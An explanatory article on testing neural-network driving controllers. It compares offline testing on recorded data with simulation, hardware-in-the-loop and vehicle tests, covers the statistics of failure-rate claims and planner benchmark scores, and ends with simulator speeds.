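# Online and hardware-in-the-loop testing of learned controllers: the limits set by simulation cost, network size and reinforcement learning

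## Closed-loop tests, from simulation to physical hardware

A learned controller turns observations into commands for a physical system, using a mapping learned from data or by trial and error. It is usually a neural network or a larger system that contains one. Such controllers steer cars, balance robots and regulate the air flow in engines. Control engineers call the physical system, or a simulated version of it, the plant.

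Testing a controller differs from testing an image classifier because the controller's commands change the state of the plant, which determines what the controller observes next. Engineers can test the network outside this loop on recorded data, reproduce the loop in a simulator, or include the real computer and eventually the real vehicle in it. More realistic tests tend to be more informative and more expensive, so developers have to decide how many of each kind to run and how far to trust the results.

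### One pass through the loop

In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) ran three networks that keep a car in its lane using one forward-facing camera. They ran them in PreScan, a commercial driving simulator. At each time step, the simulator renders the image that the car's camera would record, and the network takes that image and returns a steering angle. The simulator applies the angle to its model of the car, calculates the car's position one step later, and renders the next image from there. The cycle repeats until the run's time is up.

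On a physical car, the same cycle has to run in real time. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) drove a small model car whose camera produced an image every 50 milliseconds. The network took about 15 milliseconds to process each image, and the car received a new command roughly every 50.5 milliseconds. A full-size car at 30 km/h would travel about 42 cm between commands.

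A steering error acts on the car's position in two stages. It first turns the car slightly away from the direction of the lane, and the wrong heading then carries the car sideways. For a car with speed v and wheelbase L on a straight road, a steering error e changes the heading and the sideways offset in each step of length Δt as follows:

- new heading = heading + (v Δt / L) × tan e
- new offset = offset + v Δt × sin(heading)

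If a constant error e goes uncorrected, the car's offset after a distance s is roughly s² × tan e / (2L), where L is the wheelbase. With a wheelbase of 2.7 m, an error of 1° puts the car 1.5 m off course after about 22 m. At 30 km/h, that takes 2.6 seconds, or about 50 camera images.

Whether the offset grows that way depends on how the controller responds to the next image, which shows the lane markings shifted to one side. A good controller steers back, and the error stays small. Lambertenghi and colleagues included some laps with recoveries from off-track positions in their training data. A network trained without such examples may respond too weakly or steer in the wrong direction, which makes the following image even less like the training images. In one scenario from Ul Haq and colleagues, a network's error stayed below 1° on every image of a prepared sequence, but when the same network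 steered the simulated car, the car drifted more than 1.5 m from the centre of the lane.

Those two results come from different modes of testing, offline and online. Offline testing checks the network's outputs on a fixed dataset, so no output affects a later input. Each image has a reference steering angle from a human driver or the simulator, and the tester averages the gap between that angle and the network's output. Online testing runs the controller in the closed loop and examines what the car does.

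### Which parts are real

Online tests differ in how much of the loop is physical. Dai, Ke and colleagues (2019), in *Unified Simulation and Test Platform for Control Systems of Unmanned Vehicles*, divide the loop into four blocks, and the division works for drones and boats as well as for cars:

- command = controller(sensor data)
- vehicle state = vehicle(command, scene)
- scene = surroundings(vehicle state)
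- sensor data = sensors(vehicle state, scene)

Each test mode swaps a different set of simulated blocks for real ones.

| Mode | Controller | Vehicle motion | Sensor data | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline testing | Network software | None | Fixed dataset, real or simulated | None beyond the dataset |
| Model-in-the-loop | A model of the controller | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated |
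| Software-in-the-loop (SIL) | Its actual software, on an ordinary computer | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated |
| Processor-in-the-loop | Its compiled software, on the target processor | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated |
| Hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) | Its real computer, with real connections | Simulated, sometimes with a few real parts | Simulated | Simulated |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop (ViL) | On the vehicle's computer or a workstation | Real | Simulated | Simulated |
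| Mixed reality | On the vehicle's computer or a workstation | Real | Real, with simulated objects inserted | Real, plus simulated objects |
| Track or road test | Normally the vehicle's own computer | Real | Real | Real |

Model-in-the-loop testing comes early, when the controller may still be a block diagram in a design tool. SIL replaces the diagram with the code the vehicle will run. Dai and colleagues note that a SIL test can run much faster than real time because the controller and plant can share one computer. Processor-in-the-loop testing runs the compiled code on the type of chip the vehicle will carry, and the simulator usually pauses until the chip returns each output. In HIL the simulator cannot pause, because the real computer needs signals in real time.

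NVIDIA's Drive Constellation, an early HIL system for self-driving cars, consisted of two servers, according to *The State of Modeling, Simulation, and Data Utilization within Industry* (2019). One simulated the world and produced the sensor data. The other held the vehicle computer, which ran the complete, unmodified driving software and sent its commands back to the first. Some rigs also include mechanical parts. *Transfer of Reinforcement Learning-Based Controllers from Model- to Hardware-in-the-Loop* (2023) describes an engine controller that was run first with an emulated engine control unit, then on a rig with a production control unit and a real turbocharger, throttle valves and injectors.

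In ViL testing, a real vehicle responds to a simulated world. *Diagnosing and Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Operational Safety Using Multiple Simulation Modalities* (2024) used a dynamometer, which lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place, and fed the car's measured motion back to the simulator. Lambertenghi and colleagues instead let their model car drive around a room. Motion-capture cameras tracked its position about 100 times a second, the simulator moved a virtual car to the same place, and the controller received the virtual car's view. For mixed reality, they kept the real camera image and pasted simulated obstacles into it. A related scheme, scenario-in-the-loop, adds physical props such as pedestrian dummies.

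Papers use these labels less consistently than the table suggests. *The CAT Vehicle Testbed* (2018) uses "hardware in the loop" for a set-up that includes a whole car, which is called ViL here. *Diagnosing and Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Operational Safety* uses "model-in-the-loop" for a test of a vision network along a fixed trajectory. The network's output doesn't affect the car's path in that test, so it belongs with offline testing. Where the controller ran also matters. Lambertenghi and colleagues ran theirs on a workstation in every mode, including the fully physical drives, to keep delays comparable, so their results don't show how the software would perform on a computer small enough to fit in the car.

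### What counts as one test

An online test starts from a configuration, a set of parameters for the shape of the road, the car's starting state, the weather and the other traffic. Ul Haq and colleagues described each configuration with 32 values and added constraints to exclude unreasonable combinations, such as driving faster than 20 km/h on a steep curve. Even so, there are more than four billion combinations. They ran 90 in their main comparison, enough for every pair of attribute values to occur together at least once.

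An episode is one closed-loop run from the starting state to success, failure or a time limit. An episode's length can decide the result. In two of the runs by Ul Haq and colleagues, the car stayed just inside the permitted distance from the lane centre, but the researchers found that it would have moved further from the centre on a longer road.

The oracle is the rule that decides whether a run passed. For lane keeping, Ul Haq and colleagues recorded the car's greatest distance from the lane centre, set the limit at about 1 m, and considered the car out of its lane at 1.5 m. A drift of 1.2 m would fail under the stricter limit and pass under the looser one. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lists many alternatives. A common one is time-to-collision, the time until two objects meet if both keep their present speed and path. Testers can also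 write requirements in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that must hold over time, and let software check them during the run.

A classifier needs none of this machinery. It is stateless, which means its output depends only on its current input, and a tester can mark each answer right or wrong by itself. The steering network in Lambertenghi's model car is also stateless, since it maps the current camera image directly to a command, but the car's position depends on every earlier command. Other controllers also use past inputs. Chauffeur, one of the networks that Ul Haq and colleagues tested, computes each steering angle from the previous 100 images, which is five seconds of driving at 20 images a second. In either case the oracle evaluates the whole sequence of actions, because one bad angle may do no harm, while a long series of slightly wrong ones may put the car off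 the road.

### How many runs a safety claim needs

The time that a test campaign takes follows from three numbers:

total time = number of runs × time per run ÷ number of parallel test stations

Adding a test station requires another computer for SIL, another copy of the vehicle's computer with a real-time simulator attached for HIL, and another vehicle and space for it for ViL.

The number of runs needed depends on the claim they must support. If a controller fails in a fraction p of its runs, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 0.05 and solving for p gives the largest failure rate that is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with n runs without a failure. The answer is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This approximation is called the rule of three.

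Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. At 30 seconds each, these take 25 hours on one station or two and a half hours on ten. If the test plan allows one failure, the same claim needs about 4,700 runs. Showing a rate below 1 in a million would take one station almost three years, even if no run failed.

Thirty seconds is optimistic for a detailed simulator. Ul Haq and colleagues ran more than 700 scenarios in around 350 hours, or about half an hour each. At that pace 3,000 runs would take one station about nine weeks. Physical tests are scarcer still. The network in Lambertenghi's model car completed all five of its real drives in the easiest scenario. Five clean runs leave room for a failure rate of up to 45%. (The 3/n shortcut gives 60%, since it is accurate only for larger n.)

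On public roads, the same rule requires about 300 million miles without an event that happens once in 100 million miles. Tang and colleagues cite a similar finding, that automated cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles to demonstrate their reliability.

All these figures assume that the runs are independent, and many test campaigns contain fewer independent runs than they appear to. Lambertenghi and colleagues logged more than 1.9 million controller predictions, but only 126 driving runs in their main comparison. Predictions within a drive depend on one another, so a tester can count only the drives. Similar configurations cause a milder version of the problem. If 3,000 runs consist of 30 roads with 100 small variations each, and the road largely determines the outcome, the evidence is closer to 30 runs than to 3,000, and the bound is about 10%. Repeating one configuration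 in a deterministic simulator adds no evidence. Repetition helps only when something varies between runs, such as sensor noise or the actions of a partly random policy (the mapping from observations to actions that reinforcement learning produces).

The configurations also have to be a representative sample of the conditions the claim is about. A bound from tests on sunny, empty roads applies only to those conditions. The 90 configurations of Ul Haq and colleagues cover pairs of attributes evenly, which is a good way to look for faults, but snow, fog and curves do not occur in even proportions in real traffic. Search-based testing is even less representative, because it uses earlier results to choose new tests that are more likely to fail. Its failure count is useful for debugging but is a poor guide to how often the controller would fail in service. A bound from simulation applies only to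 the simulated car and does not account for the reality gap, the difference between behaviour in simulation and in its physical counterpart. If the developers retrain the network, they have a new controller and must restart the count from zero.

Regulators ask for a mixture of tests. A UN forum approved global rules for automated driving in June 2026 that require manufacturers to demonstrate validation through simulation, track testing and real-world trials, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Which kind should carry the most weight is a matter of dispute, and there are four broad views:

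- Rely on recorded data, because offline tests are quick and can use images from real roads.
- Rely on mass simulation, because a closed loop exposes errors that build up and only a very large number of runs will reach the rare ones.
- Rely on hardware, because real computers, sensors and vehicles have delays and imperfections that a simulator may leave out.
- Rely on mathematical proof, because it can cover every starting state in a defined range, while any number of clean runs leaves some untested.

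## Testing the network on recorded data, and what that misses

Offline testing is fast because each recorded image takes only one forward pass, the calculation that turns a network's input into its output. Ul Haq and colleagues tested networks from a public competition held by Udacity, an online school. Its test set holds 5,614 dashboard camera images, a little under five minutes of driving at 20 images a second. At 15 milliseconds an image, the speed of the network in Lambertenghi's model car, one computer would process the set in 84 seconds, whereas a single closed-loop run took Ul Haq and colleagues about half an hour.

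Recorded images also contain a real camera's glare, dirt and noise, which a simulator has to imitate, and the datasets can be large. *NAVSIM* (2024) describes a benchmark for driving networks that uses 120 hours of real driving, recorded with eight cameras and five laser scanners.

A fixed dataset gives the same result every time, so a developer who retrains a network can attribute a change in its score to the retraining. Closed-loop scores are noisier. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026), Wang, Jiang and colleagues estimate that the same network's score varies by about 5 points out of 100 between runs on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in the CARLA driving simulator. Repeating a fixed-dataset result exactly still requires the same software. When Ul Haq and colleagues ran the Chauffeur network on the competition's test set, its error was about 60% higher than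 the published figure, and they suspected that different versions of the software libraries were the cause.

These advantages have led many researchers to rely on offline testing. Ul Haq and colleagues listed twelve earlier studies of driving networks, eight of which used only offline testing.

### Error measures and altered images

For a steering network, testers usually report the mean absolute error (MAE) or the root mean square error (RMSE). If e₁ to eₙ are the differences between the network's angle and the reference angle on n images, then:

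- MAE = (|e₁| + |e₂| + … + |eₙ|) / n
- RMSE = √((e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) / n)

RMSE gives more weight to large errors than MAE does. A network that is exactly right on nine images and wrong by 10° on the tenth has an MAE of 1° and an RMSE of about 3.2°. A network that is wrong by 1° on all ten scores 1° on both. On the Udacity test images, Ul Haq and colleagues measured an MAE of about 0.9° for the network Autumn, 1.0° for Komanda and 1.4° for Chauffeur.

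Many newer driving networks are planners, which output a path for the next few seconds instead of a steering angle. Offline tests usually measure their displacement error, the average distance between the planned positions and the human driver's recorded positions.

Most recorded driving is uneventful, and the Udacity test images show only sunny weather. Researchers therefore make new tests by altering the images they have. DeepTest, which Tian and colleagues published in 2018, rotates and rescales images and adds artificial fog and rain. DeepRoad, from the same year, uses a generative network to repaint a scene in different weather. Since the road itself is unchanged, the right steering angle should stay about the same, and a large change in the network's output points to a fault. This spares the tester from finding a new reference angle for each image. (Some of these tools, DeepTest among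 them, pick the alterations that activate the most neurons inside the network.)

The method relies on alterations too mild to change the correct answer, which rules out a strong rotation. An altered image also still shows the road from roughly the human driver's position.

### Two controllers with the same average error

Suppose two controllers are each wrong by 1° on every image. One alternates between erring left and right, while the other always errs left. Both have an MAE and an RMSE of 1°, so neither measure shows the difference.

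If both controllers drive the car from the earlier steering example, at 30 km/h with 20 images a second, each 1° error turns the car by about 0.15° before the next image arrives. The alternating controller's car swings between straight ahead and 0.15° to the left, and after 2.6 seconds it has moved only about 3 cm sideways. The other controller's car turns a further 0.15° with every image, which produces the 1.5 m drift calculated earlier.

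Keeping the signs when averaging would separate these two, because the alternating errors cancel out. But the signed average would also be zero for a controller that steers 1° too far left for 2.6 seconds and then 1° too far right for 2.6 seconds. That car finishes 3 m off course, because the second error only straightens it. The car's position depends on the order of the errors, which an average discards.

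The example assumes that neither controller corrects its course. If a real network does, a constant bias to the left might settle into a small, harmless offset. Ordinary recordings can't show whether it would, because a human driver kept the car in its lane and the camera rarely saw the road from anywhere else. Codevilla and colleagues found in 2018 that offline error predicted closed-loop driving only weakly. Ul Haq and colleagues report that Codevilla's team improved the correlation by adding test images from two extra cameras pointed 30° to the left and right, and by using MAE instead of mean squared error.

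### The same roads, tested both ways

Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, tested Autumn and Chauffeur offline and online in the same 50 configurations. The pass/fail results differed in 44% of the configurations for Autumn and 34% for Chauffeur, and in every such case the network passed offline and failed online. The 2021 study added Komanda and raised the number of configurations to 90.

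Both tests used simulated images, so the researchers first checked that the networks handled these about as well as real ones. They generated 100 sunny configurations and matched 92 of them to stretches of the real Udacity video with similar steering angles. They called a pair consistent if the network's average error differed by no more than 2.5° between the two. About 96% of the pairs were consistent for Autumn, 97% for Komanda and 66% for Chauffeur. In all of its inconsistent pairs, Chauffeur did worse on the simulated images, perhaps because it had adapted too closely to the texture of real photographs. The 2.5° tolerance is almost three times Autumn's average error on the real test set, so the check rules out large differences in error between real and simulated images but not smaller ones.

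In the main comparison, each network passed or failed twice in each configuration, once offline and once online. It failed offline if its MAE on a prepared sequence of images reached 2.5°, and online if it let the car stray about 1 m or more from the centre of the lane. The researchers chose 2.5° because they calculated that, at an assumed speed of 30 km/h, an error of that size would carry the car 1 m sideways in the 2.7 seconds they assumed a driver takes to react.

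| Network | Passed both | Failed only offline | Failed only online | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 1 | 40 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 0 | 57 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 1 | 53 | 23 |
| All three | 44 | 2 | 150 | 74 |

Together, the networks failed 224 of their 270 online runs, and offline testing missed 150 of those failures, about two-thirds. The rank correlation between the offline error and the greatest distance from the lane centre was below 0.5 for each network.

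A large offline error was a reliable warning of online failure, which occurred in 74 of 76 such cases. The two exceptions were the borderline runs on short roads mentioned earlier. But the networks failed 83% of all their online runs, so even a random warning would usually have been right. An offline pass was very little assurance of an online one, since 77% of the configurations passed offline still failed online.

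The failure rate was high partly because the networks had learned from a single real video and then drove on simulated roads with snow and fog. A better-prepared network would fail less often.

The 2.5° limit may also be too high. It suits a car travelling in a straight line at 2.5° to the lane, which moves 1 m sideways in 22.5 m. If the error is in the angle of the front wheels, as in the example above, the car keeps turning, and an error of about 0.6° is enough to move it that far sideways over the same distance. If so, the offline test was too lenient, and some of the disagreement comes from the limit rather than from offline testing itself. Ul Haq and colleagues report that halving the limit changes the counts but leaves many disagreements, and that offline testing still gives the more optimistic results. They don't report results for a limit as low as 0.6°.

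The researchers then looked for situations where testing on recorded data could safely replace online testing. They used a statistical method to find which of the 32 attributes best predicted whether the two verdicts would agree, and ran more configurations that varied those attributes. From the results they derived simple if-then rules, then kept adding runs until they knew each rule's accuracy to within about 10 percentage points.

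The best rule for predicting agreement, which covered Chauffeur on straight roads with paved surroundings, was right only 71% of the time. The most accurate rule overall predicted disagreement for Autumn on curved roads, where it occurred in about 95% of runs. The rules also had little in common across networks. Autumn's and Chauffeur's depended mainly on the road and its markings, while Komanda's depended mainly on the weather and whether there were buildings. A developer with a new network would therefore have to derive new rules, which takes the simulator runs that the rules were meant to avoid. Three networks are a small sample, though, and a search for simple rules could have missed a more complicated pattern.

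Ul Haq and colleagues make an exception for networks that only warn the driver and never steer. They expect offline testing to be enough for these, because the network's errors can't build up in the car's position.

*Mind the Gap!* (2021) makes the same distinction but calls the two modes model-level and system-level testing. It describes model-level testing as ineffective for driving networks in production because nobody can trace how small prediction errors lead to a failure. It bases this claim on two earlier studies, so it adds little independent evidence. The closest thing to a large replication comes from research on planners.

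### Scoring a planner on recorded data

In 2023, Dauner and colleagues compared planners on nuPlan, a large driving dataset with a simulator that replays or imitates the recorded traffic. According to Wang and colleagues, the comparison found no meaningful correlation between displacement error and closed-loop driving performance. The planner that scored highest on recorded data in that year's nuPlan competition did poorly when it controlled the simulated car.

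The choice of data was part of the problem. *NAVSIM* reports that about three quarters of the scenes in nuScenes, another popular dataset, involve driving straight on. A small network that received only the car's own speed and motion, and no images, matched the best published displacement errors on nuScenes. Displacement error also penalises any safe path that differs from the human driver's.

The NAVSIM benchmark deals with both problems. It excludes scenes that a car could handle by holding its speed and direction. On the full dataset, that strategy scored 79% and human drivers scored 91%. On the remaining scenes, the strategy scored 22% and the humans scored 95%.

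They also replaced the distance from the human path with a short calculation of what the plan would lead to. The planner receives the real sensor data once and returns a path for the next four seconds. A simplified overhead simulation then moves the car along that path, ten steps a second, while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The result is the PDM score, named after an existing planner:

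score = NC × DAC × (5 TTC + 5 EP + 2 C) / 12

NC is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user and 0.5 if it causes one with a static object. DAC is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area. TTC measures whether the time-to-collision stayed above a limit, EP measures progress along the route relative to a safe maximum, and C measures comfort. A smooth and safe plan that makes 60% of the possible progress scores (5 + 3 + 2) / 12, or 0.83. A plan that causes a collision with another car scores 0, however close it stayed to the human path.

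The planner gets no feedback during the four seconds, so this is still offline testing, though with a better oracle. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classifies it the same way.

Wang and colleagues checked how well the new score predicts closed-loop results, using published figures for eight planners that had both a PDM score and a Bench2Drive driving score. The rank correlation was 0.90, where 1 would mean both tests rank the planners in the same order. For displacement error, they report a correlation of −0.36 across seven planners, where a perfect predictor would reach −1 because lower errors are better. However, the seven pairs of scores they list give −0.14. With so few planners, neither of these two values is distinguishable from zero.

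The sample is also small, with only eight planners, so an approximate 95% confidence interval for the 0.90 correlation runs from about 0.5 to 0.98. The planners differed in their sensors, network designs and training data as well.

SafeDrive, a cautious planner, was the only clear exception. It scored best of the eight on avoiding collisions and staying on the road, and ranked third on the PDM score, but it came fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues suggest its slowness as a plausible explanation, which they did not test. Hesitation barely affects a planner's score over four seconds, but on a whole route the car may miss a green light, wait through the red, fall behind and collect penalties for driving too slowly.

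Progress was the best single predictor of the driving score, with a correlation of 0.83. The collision mark had a correlation of only 0.45, mainly because all eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on it. The high overall correlation is therefore useful for ranking planners by general ability, but less useful for predicting which of them will crash. It is also based on averages over many scenes, so two tests can rank eight planners in nearly the same order and still disagree about most of the individual scenes that go wrong, which are what Ul Haq and colleagues counted.

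Recorded traffic also can't react to the planner. If the planner cuts in sharply ahead of another car, the recorded car carries on as before, and the manoeuvre may look safe. In a closed loop with reactive traffic, the other driver may brake or swerve.

### Adding off-course views to a recording

In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) tried to capture some of the closed loop's effect without running the loop. Their two-stage method became the second version of NAVSIM. Before testing any planner, they turn each recorded scene into a 3D model and render what the cameras would see four seconds later from a range of positions. These positions lie up to 2 m to either side of the human driver's position, in steps of 0.5 m, and at 5 m intervals along the road.

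The planner first makes a plan from the real images, and the overhead simulation computes where that plan would take the car. The planner then makes a new plan from each of the rendered views. The views closest to where the first plan ended count most towards the second-stage score, which is multiplied by the first-stage score. A planner that drifts to the left is therefore judged mainly on how well it recovers from there.

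Cao and colleagues compared scores from the two-stage test with scores from eight-second closed-loop runs of 83 planners in nuPlan's simulator. The correlation was 0.89, against 0.83 when they scored a single plan from the real starting point. Displacement error and nuPlan's own score for recorded data had almost no correlation with the closed-loop score. The two-stage test needs about 13 forward passes per scene, which can all run in parallel, while the closed loop needs 80 in sequence. With a quarter of the rendered views, the correlation stayed above 0.85. Preparing the views takes one to two hours of computing per scene, but the developers do this only once.

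The increase in correlation from 0.83 to 0.89 is useful but modest, and both figures probably make the method look better than it is. The 83 planners included very crude ones, such as planners that hold a constant speed, and a wide spread of ability makes a high correlation easier to get. The planners in nuPlan's simulator also receive the true positions of other road users instead of images, so the comparison did not test the rendered images.

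Cao and colleagues ran a separate check with a camera-based planner called LTF. It scored 62.3 on real images and 61.0 on rendered images of the same views, so rendering alone had little effect on the score. On views from off-course positions, its score fell to 44.2. This is fairly good evidence that the planner handles such positions badly, which a test on the original recordings alone would not have revealed. Cao and colleagues do not claim that their scores predict driving on real roads.

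### Rejecting bad networks early

People who defend offline testing can accept most of this. They only need a failure to be a good enough reason to stop, even if a pass doesn't prove that a network is safe. Stopping then avoids spending weeks of simulator time on a network that can't follow a lane. Ul Haq and colleagues themselves treat offline testing as a normal step straight after training.

Their figures partly support this use. A tester who skipped the online run whenever a network failed offline would have saved 76 of the 270 runs and wrongly rejected only two. The other 194 runs would still have been necessary, and 150 of them failed.

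Choosing between networks by offline error is harder. Chauffeur had the largest error of the three on the real test images, but it failed slightly fewer online runs, 72 against 76 for each of the others. That difference is small enough to be chance, so the result shows only that offline error did not help rank three networks of similar quality.

A filter also has to include scenes that a bad network will fail. A planner that can't see its surroundings would pass a filter based on displacement error on nuScenes. The harder scenes in NAVSIM's second version are much better at separating bad planners from good ones. Cao and colleagues report that, in March 2026, a planner that held its speed and direction scored 11.4 on these scenes, while the best planner working from sensor data scored 54.5.

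Offline scores may be most informative for comparing successive versions of one network. In 2025, a team at the robotaxi company Waymo reported that offline error and closed-loop failure rates followed a regular mathematical relationship as the team gave one type of network more data and computing power. According to Wang and colleagues, that relationship does not hold across different types of network. A developer who keeps the same design could therefore use offline error to estimate how much a larger version will improve, but would first need to test several earlier versions in closed loop to establish the relationship.

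Many researchers now report both kinds of result. *MomADv2* (2026), for example, evaluates a planner on nuScenes, NAVSIM and Bench2Drive and treats the three benchmarks as complementary.

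## Testing in simulation at scale

A closed-loop simulator can expose errors that offline tests miss, and it makes dangerous tests harmless. Ul Haq, Shin and Briand (2022), in *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems*, tested a self-driving car in the CARLA simulator, where a crash lost them only the time needed to start the next run. During each run, their software could make the car in front brake or swerve, change a pedestrian's direction and thicken the fog.

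A tester can also change one condition and keep everything else the same, provided the simulator is repeatable, which some are not. A team on a test track can wet the road but can't exactly reproduce the weather and the other drivers' behaviour. In *SceneFactory*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a simulator that calculates the tyres' grip from the road surface and the depth of water on it. They ran a driving network trained only on dry asphalt in the same 64 scenes on three surfaces. It reached its goal 77.9% of the time on dry asphalt, 78.0% under half a millimetre of water, and 8.0% in a "hard rain" setting that left the tyres almost no grip.

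Simulated tests are also easy to run in parallel, because adding a test station only requires renting another computer. Tang and colleagues attribute the widespread use of simulators in research to the high cost of testing on real roads.

Applied Intuition, which sells simulation software, says it aims to validate driver-assistance and self-driving products entirely in simulation, but it does not claim to have done so yet. According to its *SPACeR* page, its model of how other road users behave can run over 200 scenarios a second on one graphics processor (GPU), or about 17 million a day. This figure is the vendor's own and covers only the traffic. Running the controller under test and generating any camera images would take extra time.

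### Where the time goes

At each step, a simulator has four jobs. If it does them one after another:

step time = physics + other traffic + sensor data + controller

The physics calculation moves the vehicles. Other traffic can take almost no computation if the simulator replays recorded movements, but it takes a network calculation per car if the other drivers must react. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) used both methods. In its main test a network drove all 32 cars in a scene, and in another it drove one car while the rest repeated their recorded movements. Sensor data can range from a short list of objects to a set of camera images. The controller then runs its own forward pass, which can take up most of the time if the network is large.

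Zhu and colleagues timed one step for 1,024 cars spread over 64 scenes. They compared their simulator, which handles all the cars together on a GPU, with a version that mostly loops through the cars one at a time.

| Part of the step | One car at a time | All cars together |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | 2,934 ms | 54 ms |
| Working out what each car observes | 1,772 ms | 23 ms |
| Scoring and checking for crashes | 629 ms | 30 ms |
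| Applying the commands | 299 ms | 25 ms |
| Resets and overhead | 49 ms | 32 ms |
| Whole step | 5,683 ms | 135 ms |

The parts in the last column add up to more than 135 ms because some overlap. The simulator runs every car the same way, so other traffic has no separate row. The breakdown doesn't list camera rendering or time for the driving network.

Only 16 of the 54 ms for physics went on simulating motion, and the rest went on writing data to the physics engine and reading it back. Handling the cars together therefore helps with much more than simulating motion, because it also removes thousands of small transfers and separate calculations.

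Simulating many cars in parallel doesn't make an individual run fast. Zhu and colleagues' controller issues 30 commands per simulated second, so a step of 135 ms is about four times slower than real time. A 50-second episode would take over three minutes, but about a thousand cars would finish at once. This works very well for a tester who has already chosen all the configurations, but is less useful for one who needs the result of each run before choosing the next.

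Running the controller can easily take longer than the simulation itself. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play* reports that PufferDrive, an open-source driving simulator, runs at more than a million steps per second, but at about 46,000 when running and training the network are included. If both figures come from the same machine, the simulator took less than 5% of the total time. Its share would be higher in a test, which involves no training.

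### Object positions or camera images

The fastest driving simulators give the controller the position, speed and size of each nearby object, and some points that mark the road, instead of rendering an image. *SceneFactory* uses seven numbers to describe each neighbouring car. A colour image of 512 × 512 pixels contains almost 800,000 numbers, and to calculate them the simulator has to work out which surface is visible at each pixel and how it is lit.

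Lists of numbers also suit a GPU well, because it can update thousands of scenes with the same few operations. Images need much more memory. *Isaac Lab* (2025), which describes NVIDIA's robot simulator, reports that a GPU ran out of memory when more than 48 of the simulator's standard cameras ran in parallel. Two camera types that use less memory, one of which draws many views as tiles of a single image, allowed several thousand scenes at once.

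Published simulation speeds are hard to compare. *GPUSimBench* (2026) defines throughput as the number of parallel scenes multiplied by the steps in each, divided by the time taken, and counts only the time spent on physics. *Learning to Drift with Individual Wheel Drive* (2025) describes a simulator that moves a million cars 30 times a second on one GPU, or 30 million steps per second, but it was designed for speed over fidelity. *GPUDrive* reports more than a million steps per second for another simulator. Zhu and colleagues cite a peak of 2.3 million for the same simulator, which falls to about 200,000 if parked cars and others that don't need to move are excluded.

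How simulators rank by speed depends on how that speed is measured. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) ranks GPUDrive above Waymax, a simulator from Waymo. Zhu and colleagues measured 64 million steps per second for Waymax, but a script, rather than a network, drove each car at constant speed. They warn that such figures are not directly comparable.

Simulation speeds are more useful when measured with the controller running. *PufferDrive 2.0* (Cornelisse, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compares three simulators on the same GPU while a network learned to drive in them. PufferDrive ran at 320,000 steps per second, GPUDrive at 50,000 and the older Nocturne at 2,000. On a newer GPU, PufferDrive reached 390,000, according to *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026). More detailed simulators are slower. *DriveMLP* (2026) reports that, even after nuPlan had been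 made over 100 times faster, training in it for 100 million steps took about 30 hours on four GPUs and 48 processor cores, or about 930 steps per second.

CARLA with cameras, a laser scanner and a large driving network is at the slow end. Ul Haq and colleagues' runs averaged five minutes and lasted at most 2,500 steps, so a step took at least 0.12 seconds on average.

| Simulator | What the controller receives | Steps per second | Source |
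|---|---|---|---|
| PufferDrive | Object positions | 320,000 | Cornelisse and colleagues |
| GPUDrive | Object positions | 50,000 | Cornelisse and colleagues |
| SceneFactory | Object positions, with detailed vehicle physics | 19,250 | Zhu and colleagues |
| nuPlan, sped up | Object positions | About 930 | *DriveMLP* |
| CARLA | Camera images and laser scans | 8 at most | Ul Haq and colleagues |

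All but the last figure include training, and the hardware varies, so only the large differences mean much.

These differences change which safety claims are practical to test. By the rule of three, a claim of fewer than one failure in a million runs needs about three million runs without a failure. PufferDrive's scenarios last nine seconds, or 90 steps. If each scenario contains 32 cars, all driven by a network, and the tester counts only one of them, three million runs would take about seven and a half hours at 320,000 steps per second. At five minutes a run, CARLA would need more than 28 years on one machine. However, the PufferDrive runs would not all be independent. PufferDrive uses recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which has about 500,000 training scenarios, so each would have to appear about six times.

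The bigger limitation is that these tests cover only part of the vehicle. A network that maps camera images straight to steering angles, like the three lane-keeping networks tested earlier, can't run in PufferDrive. In a system with separate parts for perception and planning, only the planner can run, and it receives perfect information. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* notes that PufferDrive, GPUDrive and nuPlan all assume full observability, so a pedestrian hidden behind a van still appears in the planner's input. PufferDrive 2.0 also lacked traffic lights and overpasses when Cornelisse and colleagues released it in December 2025.

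Many fast simulators also simplify the car. GPUDrive and Waymax use a "bicycle model", which calculates the car's path from its speed and steering angle and leaves out suspension and tyre grip. Zhu and colleagues trained driving networks with each kind of physics, then tested them on the other. Networks trained with detailed physics succeeded 99.5% of the time on the bicycle model, but those trained on the bicycle model succeeded only 47.3% of the time with detailed physics. A good result on the bicycle model was therefore weak evidence of a good result even in a more detailed simulation.

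One compromise is to draw very simple images. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) extends PufferDrive with a camera view in which cars and people are plain boxes, lanes are flat strips and traffic lights are small spheres. The resulting simulator, Gigapixel, produces about 50,000 steps per second on one GPU. *Pictura* (2026) describes a similar extension. A network that takes images can drive in such a world, but Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that Gigapixel can't show debris, unusual obstacles, weather or lighting.

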